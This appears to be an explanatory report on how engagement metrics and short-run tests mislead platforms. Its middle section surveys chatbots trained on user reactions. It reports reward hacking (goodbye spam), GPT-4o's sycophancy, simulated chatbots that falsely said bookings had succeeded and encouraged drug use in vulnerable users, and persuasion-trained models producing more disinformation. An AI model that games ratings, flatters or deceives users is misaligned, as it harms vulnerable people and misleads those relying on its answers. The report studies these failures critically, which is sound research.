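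Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a model of it. Each creator makes one post and decides how much to invest in quality, q, and in gaming, g, which covers tricks such as sensational headlines. In the simplest version,

engagement = q + g

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

cost to the creator = q + γg

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of a post that took no effort, and γ is the cost of a unit of gaming. Gaming is always cheaper than quality, so γ is below 1. Users ignore any post with a negative benefit. From the remaining posts, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement, and being shown is worth 1 to its creator.

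If t and α are both 1, a creator who puts nothing into quality can use up to 1 unit of gaming before the user loses interest. To use 3 units and keep the user, the creator has to add 2 units of quality. Posts with more gaming therefore also tend to be of higher quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where all users are alike and gaming takes effort.

They looked for this pattern in the tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected, using anger as the measure of gaming and likes as the measure of quality. Angrier tweets had somewhat more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feeds. This is weak support for the model, because anger may itself attract likes, which would produce the correlation even if the model were wrong.

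In the model, making a metric costlier to game can lower the quality of what people see. No creator will spend more than 1 on a post, because being shown is worth only 1. If gaming is free, a creator who spends the full amount can put all of it into quality and still add 2 units of gaming. If gaming costs 0.5 a unit, the same creator gets the most engagement by spending two-thirds of the money on gaming, which buys 4/3 units of gaming and leaves enough for only 1/3 of a unit of quality.

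Most creators spend less than the maximum, because the loser gets nothing back. With two creators, the model's equilibrium gives these averages for the post that the user sees:

| Ranking | Quality | Gaming | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, gaming costs 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

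Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would then spend less effort working out how to game them. But in this example users are slightly better off when gaming takes more effort, even though quality is much lower. When gaming takes no effort, the tricks cancel out everything users gain from quality. So this result isn't a good reason for a platform that cares about its users' benefit to make gaming easier.

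Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are identical and effortless posts have some value (α > 0), users do better with random recommendations than with either form of engagement ranking, because random recommendations give creators no reason to use tricks. With two kinds of user, engagement ranking can be better or worse than random. Ranking by quality would be best in this example, but a platform usually can't observe quality directly.

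Ranking by engagement can reduce total engagement. If users differ widely in how many tricks they will tolerate, each creator aims at a small group and has little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct such a case, in which ranking by quality produces more total engagement. This can't happen in the simplest version of their model, with identical users.

In the model, users know what a post is worth to them before they open it. Real clickbait works because users don't know this, so the model probably understates how much a creator can gain from a misleading headline.

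### What engagement gets right

A ranking that ignores engagement isn't necessarily better for users. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users may have welcomed that drop, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the usual ranking included quality terms as well as predicted engagement, so its lower share of untrustworthy posts can't be attributed to engagement alone.

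Some kinds of engagement are also better evidence than others, so a platform that finds its clicks misleading can look for more reliable signals in the same logs. Workshop participants considered bookmarking a post or following its author more informative about long-run use than a like. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than another ten minutes of scrolling.

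Asking people what they want has problems too. Platforms can survey only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of posts, so they train models to predict the answers everyone else would give. At one platform in the workshop, the predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers. Wording also matters, since people often give quite different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On a five-point scale, nearly everyone picks 4 or 5. YouTube once dealt with this by offering five options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three degrees of good in between.

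A platform may also hesitate to give people what they say they want. From roughly twenty tweets per person, Milli and colleagues picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had picked. But they were less partisan mainly because fewer came from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because fewer attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. The twenty tweets may have included few civil posts from political opponents, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get a better result.

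## What do chatbots learn to do when rewarded for users' reactions?

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a recommender can only choose among posts that other people have written, so training a chatbot on users' reactions can change the content of its answers as well as their tone. Developers have mostly trained chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Users' reactions cost less and come from the people the product is meant to serve, but those people are often asking about their own lives and rarely check the answers.

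### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta tried rewarding a chatbot for the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a reaction that was frequent enough to train on, clearly positive and linked to users coming back. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but at Meta's scale that is still a lot of data.

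The researchers compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in the share with a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share with a thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

This is a correlation, and people who already like a product probably both give hearts and return. The most successful version of the chatbot raised hearts from 0.100% to 0.128% of messages. Even if giving hearts caused people to return, the same estimate implies that this rise would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

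Han and colleagues next trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply is to get a heart. They used a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. The model scores a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests.

That looks like an excellent proxy, but nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

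Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward. Every version weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, and only the weight on hearts differed. The researchers tested each version live on randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

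| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" are twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training on hearts therefore taught the chatbot to write goodbyes, even though ending a conversation doesn't make it pleasant. In reply to one user's greeting, it said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

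Goodbyes explain very little of the 28% increase, however. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2 more replies per hundred than the baseline. If each of those replies became twice as likely to get a heart, hearts would rise by about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The change in tone is harder to call hacking, because a warm reply may be what someone wants from a casual chat.

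Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. But "bye" had already become nearly three times as common in the moderate version. This was more than half of the total increase, and a team looking only for absurd conversations would have missed it.

The 16% drop in helpfulness means little as a percentage, because the score comes from a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary. The model was trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Under the standard formula for such models, a gap of 0.25 between two answers means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. The loss is real, but smaller than "16% less helpful" suggests.

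Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the heart-trained versions came back more often. Retention was a main reason for choosing hearts, and a chatbot that keeps ending conversations could easily reduce retention.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

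OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

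An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If user approval has a weight of 0.3, the correction wins by 1.06 to 0.94. Two changes that each give approval a weight of 0.3 would therefore pass a test for flattery when tested separately. Together they give it a weight of 0.6, and the flattering answer wins by 1.18 to 1.12.

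OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the model.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release on testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good.

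*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested them on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the winning version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

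So training and A/B testing probably pushed the model in the same direction. Training rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B tests then selected the version that brought people back. Hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation, and Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations, whereas OpenAI's testers found HH too eager to keep them going.

The two accounts differ on the warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

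It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without that signal. The Times reports that staff who examined HH concluded that its training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. Their conclusion fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't measure the signal's effect.

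Going back to the earlier version didn't solve the problem either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, including the March version the company had just restored. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. This is a practical weakness of defining hacking against a base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. A company that compares each version only with the one before can miss a decline that began several versions ago.

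OpenAI defends its interest in return rates by calling its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson told the Times that a returning user shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This argument is reasonable, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company-wide goal can influence which version a product team ships, even though it is not a training reward.

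### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation what training on thumbs-up ratings could do (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

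| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs or steal | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To say that the booking had worked, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
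| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The researchers partly built this result in, because the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Even so, the chatbot might not have learned it. The original model almost never gave harmful replies in most of these settings, and the training method could only reinforce replies that the model happened to produce. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it.

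Most real people who talk to a chatbot about their drug use don't want it to encourage that use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The rest were independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to advise everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions didn't directly say that the user was gullible.

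The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. With invented numbers, suppose independent users give a thumbs-up to 80% of sensible replies and 10% of harmful ones, while vulnerable users give one to 20% of sensible replies and 90% of harmful ones. The average share of thumbs-up is then

sensible advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.788

harmful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.116

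harmful advice for the vulnerable only: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.802

Harming every user would score very badly, but harming only the vulnerable ones scores 1.4 points higher than giving sensible advice. In an A/B test, that would look like a modest improvement. Making the vulnerable group smaller shrinks the advantage but never reverses it, so in principle an optimiser that can tell the groups apart always gains by treating them differently. In practice, a very small group might provide too few examples to learn from, but the effect showed little sign of weakening when vulnerable users made up 2% of the total.

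A chatbot can learn tricks that work on paid annotators in general, but it can't tailor them to one person because it usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it. Training on users' reactions is a little riskier because users' own messages reveal a great deal about them.

### What safety training and model judges fixed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviours by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This wasn't very effective, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. The chatbot did score better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

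Those tests weren't sensitive to the harm. The chatbots often scored about the same before and after training on user ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference, presumably because the tests included nobody like those users.

Using another language model as a judge worked better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried four variants, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no variant was clearly best.

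Using a judge to filter out harmful replies failed for two reasons. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised harmful replies quite well, but the chatbot learned from borderline replies that the judge let through and went on to produce plainly harmful ones. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognise the harm. The booking chatbot stopped lying about tickets and learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A user would soon discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never realise that the chatbot had steered them away from a trip.

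When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so we can't use it to determine whether the chatbot was deliberately deceiving anyone. But the result suggests that asking a chatbot to think first won't stop it from giving advice that training has rewarded.

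None of these experiments involved real users, and Williams and colleagues accept that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good time and became more generous with their ratings. The Meta trial later confirmed part of the finding with real people, since a chatbot trained on their reactions learned to exploit a superficial pattern in those reactions. But the pattern involved goodbyes, which are mostly harmless, and the trial didn't check whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

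Later work has shown that models respond to what they know about a user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models and found that personal details made them more emotionally agreeable. The effect on whether the models kept to their own views depended on the role they were playing. OpenAI also wrote that memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

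Some chatbot users are certainly vulnerable. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. We can't tell from these figures how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or whether training had taught it to treat vulnerable people differently.

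### Writing to win an audience

Businesses and campaigns may also train models to write whatever an audience prefers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this in three simulated contests: selling electronics, campaigning for election and posting about news events. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of messages from the same product description, biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, then chose between the messages in each pair.

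In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the reasons audience members gave. The table shows the second method's results. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus the 50% it would get by chance. GPT-4o judged how many messages were misleading or harmful.

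| Contest and model | Gain in win rate | Share of problem messages before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%, populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%, populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
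| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%, unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%, unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou found these problems even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model invented a silicone case for a watch. In another, it changed a death toll of "at least 78" to 80.

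The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. On 1,024 test articles, that would be about 17 posts before training and 49 after, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter. The changes in sales are much less convincing, because a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% would be about three extra pitches in 1,024.

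The abstract also combines results from different models. It reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the increase in disinformation came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. For sales, it reports the gain from one training method alongside the misrepresentation from the other.

Most of the extra success can't have come from the misleading messages. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by only 0.3 points, so even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation gives at most about 3 of the 7.5 points. In most of these contests, the misleading claims look like a by-product of learning to write in a more persuasive style.

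El and Zou checked the sales result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. That is good evidence that a simulated audience can predict which pitch people will choose, but the participants could not find out whether they would have been happy with the product.

### Why users reward agreement

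Researchers or another language model controlled the simulated users in these experiments, but experiments with people show that the basic tendency is real. In 2026, the psychologists Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to choose a romantic or relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings.

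Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt that they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on both enjoyment and depth of thinking.

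In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked to three kinds of chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so their preference doesn't seem to rest on a mistaken belief that flattery is more useful.

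The clearest evidence that such preferences can work against users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less empathetic, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Yet they were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again than people who talked to a non-sycophantic model (Fortune, 2026). A company that chose between versions based on return visits would therefore favour the one that made people worse at judging their own conflicts.

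Asking users for more detailed ratings might not reduce sycophancy. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants rated advisers as less manipulative the more the advisers agreed with them, whether the adviser was a human or a chatbot. PsyPost describes experiments on political topics in which people saw chatbots as unbiased when they agreed with them and biased when they disagreed. A company that asked its users "Was this answer biased?" could therefore end up rewarding sycophancy more strongly.

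Users can also notice a problem and blame themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people with little expertise worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Many saw a difference but attributed it to how they had phrased their questions. One participant noticed that one chatbot just validated ideas while the other warned about mistakes, but still wondered whether the prompts were responsible. People who blame their prompts for bad answers have little reason to press the thumbs-down button.

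Users don't always prefer agreement. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people gave an average trust rating of 5.49 to a chatbot that presented both sides, 5.17 to one that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 to one that opposed it. They trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the agreeable one, so users may penalize constant opposition more than they reward flattery. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* also mentions a survey in which people said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. People may not choose in a conversation what they say they want in a survey, but the backlash against GPT-4o shows that at least some users dislike obvious flattery.

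### Feeling that you have learned

Hall and Hart's participants *felt* that they had learned more from a chatbot that challenged them, and their longer replies suggest that they were thinking harder. Neither finding shows that they did learn more, and a relationship problem has no set of correct answers to test them against. People's own judgments of how well they have done can be wrong, as in the Turkish school trial, where students with GPT Tutor believed that they had done better on the exam when they hadn't.

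*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) measured learning by having 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A chatbot with default behaviour and one told to be sycophantic both made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers.

Agreement could make people more certain of a wrong idea. Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule, which is "any three numbers in increasing order", and guesses "even numbers going up by two". A helper who wants to please offers 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. Both examples fit the rule as well as the guess, so the person becomes more certain without getting any closer to the rule. An example such as 1, 5, 40 might look unhelpful, but it would show that the guess was too narrow because it fits the rule and not the guess.

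In that experiment, confidence and discovery moved in opposite directions, so a chatbot trained on "Did you learn something?" might learn to make people confident. In Hall and Hart's study, the challenging chatbot would have scored better on the same question. The difference may depend on whether people notice the disagreement. When a chatbot argues back, people know their view has been challenged, but examples that only support their view give them no sign of disagreement.

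Another way to measure learning is to test people without the chatbot before and after they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did this with logic puzzles. People who could get AI help cheaply improved by 1.32 points on the study's performance measure, compared with 1.95 for people without AI. The difference could well be due to chance, but the tests measured what people could do unaided, which can't be judged from a thumbs-up or a feeling of having learned.

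### When sycophancy is reward hacking

Agreeing with users is reward hacking when a chatbot learns to do it because it raises ratings or return rates, and when it leaves users with less accurate answers or worse judgement than they would otherwise have had. A chatbot can also agree with a user who is right, or comfort someone who is upset, without reward hacking. Sycophancy is only one possible hack, since the goodbyes at Meta and the imaginary tickets in the booking experiment raised ratings without involving agreement.

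Showing that a chatbot is sycophantic is much easier than showing what made it so. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or broke the law. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that 15 models dropped a significant share of their correct answers about climate change when users objected. Both studies show that sycophancy persisted after the GPT-4o update, but neither shows that user ratings caused it. Some of it may come from the text models are first trained on, and Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the contribution of reinforcement learning was still somewhat unclear.

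The extent of the harm is also uncertain. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though it says researchers increasingly agree that designing chatbots to maximise engagement is a concern. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubt that the negative view of sycophancy is complete, and are testing how people respond to different amounts of it.

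To isolate the effect of user ratings, a developer would have to train otherwise identical chatbots with and without them. Meta's three versions came close, differing only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. But Han and colleagues examined tone, helpfulness, safety and goodbyes, and didn't report whether the heart-trained versions agreed more often with users who were wrong.

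## How often does a short measure point the wrong way, and can a better one be built?

The Facebook, YouTube and Bing experiments whose results changed direction are well known partly because they are surprising. Hardly anyone writes up a change that looked slightly good after a week and still did after a year. So to estimate how often short measures mislead, we need evidence from people who routinely run ordinary experiments.

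In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In their experience, such reversals are more common when a company changes how it ranks content by quality or relevance. They also occur in some pricing experiments, and when a game pushes players to spend so much that revenue rises at first but the players then leave. Suppose a travel site raises prices for rooms booked months ahead and lowers them for rooms booked at the last minute. A two-week test would count the lost early bookings but end before most of those rooms sold at the lower price.

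The size of an effect changes much more often than its direction. A badge that Pinterest tested raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. According to the workshop, a change to a social media ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test would catch only about 15% of it.

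Rare reversals can still matter to a company that runs many experiments. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users typically run at least 10,000 a year. Suppose the short measure points the wrong way in 50 of these, or 0.5%, and 40 of the 50 look good at first. If the company launches the 1,000 changes with the best early results, including those 40, then 4% of its launches do harm. Choosing by the short measure would make reversals eight times as common among launches as among experiments.

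These conclusions apply to later use of a product, such as the number of daily users after six months. They don't cover whether users benefit, or tutoring programs.

### Few bad changes run for long

The workshop also concluded that there is little systematic public evidence on reversals, mainly because long experiments are expensive. The experiments that do run for a long time are not typical, because teams usually end a test early if the effect is very large in either direction and tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes.

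Suppose a team tests 100 changes and stops the 30 that lose viewing time in the first week. Three of those would have recovered and ended up ahead, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did, but the team never finds out. It follows the other 70, sees one reverse, and concludes that 1 change in 70 reverses, when the true figure is 4 in 100.

If instead none of the 30 would have recovered, the true figure is 1 in 100, and the team has slightly overestimated it. Analysts can often check whether a good early result lasted, but they rarely learn what would have happened after a bad one.

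### What 95% agreement means

Some of the best public figures come from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms. For each version, they used the first 14 days of data to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual outcome. They reached the same statistical conclusion from both about 95% of the time.

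They then asked what would have happened if Netflix had launched every version with a significantly positive prediction. The 63-day data would have supported 79% of those launches (the precision). Netflix would have launched only 65% of the versions that the 63-day data supported (the recall).

It may seem odd that two methods can agree 95% of the time when one misses a third of the other's successes. The figures fit together if most versions make no clear difference. Take 1,000 versions, and suppose that the 63-day data support launching 100 of them (an invented share):

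| | 63-day data support a launch | 63-day data don't |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day prediction supports a launch | 65 | 17 |
| 14-day prediction doesn't | 35 | 883 |

The methods agree on 65 + 883 = 948 versions, or about 95%. Precision is 65 out of 82, or 79%, and recall is 65 out of 100. Most of the agreement comes from the 883 versions that a team wouldn't launch under either method. In this example, a team that never launched anything would agree with the 63-day data 90% of the time, so 95% is only about 5 percentage points better than launching nothing.

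The mistakes were fairly benign, however, because no version that the prediction would have launched was significantly worse after 63 days. Zhang and colleagues also argue that low recall is acceptable because two-week tests would let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments. It would need only about 54% more to make up for the successes it missed (1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54), assuming the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones.

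The study lasted nine weeks, so it can't rule out slower reversals, such as the one Facebook found after two years. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, so a chance rise in those days raises both the prediction and the average.

The kind of measure also matters. Netflix predicted an outcome from early observations of the same outcome, so its measure was early but not narrow. Participants in the workshop said such a measure is often hard to outperform. We can't infer from its success how often a different measure, such as clicks, would mislead Netflix about whether people keep their subscriptions.

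### How a surrogate index works

Sometimes the outcome has no useful early version. Few people book two holidays in a fortnight, and no student takes next summer's exam during a two-week trial. Analysts can then build a surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out in three steps:

1. Take past records that contain both the short measures and the long-run outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the short measures.
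2. Run a short experiment on the new change, and use the model to predict the outcome for everyone in it.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people without the change from the average for people with it. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose a school has old records of a next-day quiz, a surprise test two weeks later and the final exam. In the fitted model, each extra point on the quiz adds 0.2 points to the predicted exam score, and each extra point on the surprise test adds 0.6. If a new tutor raises quiz scores by 10 points and surprise-test scores by 2, its estimated effect on the exam is

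0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 points

A tutor that makes students cram might raise quiz scores by 15 points and lower surprise test scores by 5. The index would then predict an exam gain of 0.2 × 15 − 0.6 × 5 = 0 points. A model with only the quiz might count each quiz point as 0.7 exam points, because good students do well on everything, and would predict a gain of 10.5. Avoiding this kind of error is the main advantage of combining several measures. Athey and colleagues make the same point about teaching to the test, which is easier to detect when the index includes more than one test.

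The estimate is correct under three assumptions. One is that the experiment assigns people at random, or in a way that analysts can adjust for. Another is comparability, meaning that people with the same short measures and background have the same average outcome in the old records as in the experiment. The most demanding is surrogacy, which requires the short measures to carry the whole effect. Among people with the same short measures and background, those who got the change must do no better or worse in the long run than those who didn't. In symbols,

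W ⟂ Y | S, X

where W is whether a person got the change, Y the long-run outcome, S the short measures and X the person's background. The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of".

A failure of surrogacy can't be detected in the data behind the index, because they include no one who both experienced the new change and has a recorded long-run outcome. Suppose the new tutor also bores students, so that they do worse on the exam than other students with the same quiz and surprise-test scores. If that gap could be as large as 5 points in either direction, an estimated effect of 3.2 points means only that the true effect is between −1.8 and 8.2 points. Without a limit on the size of the gap, the data can't rule out any effect.

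Comparability can also fail. Athey and colleagues describe a shop that has run informative adverts and learned from its records that people who click often go on to buy. It then tests a clickbait advert, gets many clicks and wrongly predicts many sales. Adding time spent on the site to the prediction would probably reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

The method did well in a real test. A job-training programme in Riverside, California, raised participants' employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Athey and colleagues hid the later results and built an index from the first six quarters, using records from three other Californian sites. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points for the nine-year average. The average effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so anyone who assumed that the early gain would last would have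 overestimated the benefit by more than 80%.

But an index built from the first quarter alone gave only 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results. They suggest that researchers collect indexes that have worked for particular kinds of programme, which would help with the next job-training scheme but not with a new kind of product.

### More adverts for Pandora's listeners

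The first step in building a surrogate index usually relies on records of people who chose their own behaviour. Differences in free time can make those records misleading, as with the streaming subscribers earlier. An experiment at the online radio service Pandora shows how large the error can be.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora gave randomly chosen listeners different amounts of advertising for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nearly 35 million people took part. The group with the most adverts heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

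People listened less when they heard more adverts, and the effect kept growing for more than a year. By the end it was about three times as large as in the first month or so. A one-month test would have shown the right direction but badly underestimated the size of the effect.

The researchers then tried to get the same answer without the experiment. They took the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose adverts varied for ordinary commercial reasons, and applied standard methods for estimating cause and effect from such data:

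| Method | Estimated change in listening hours from one more advert per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
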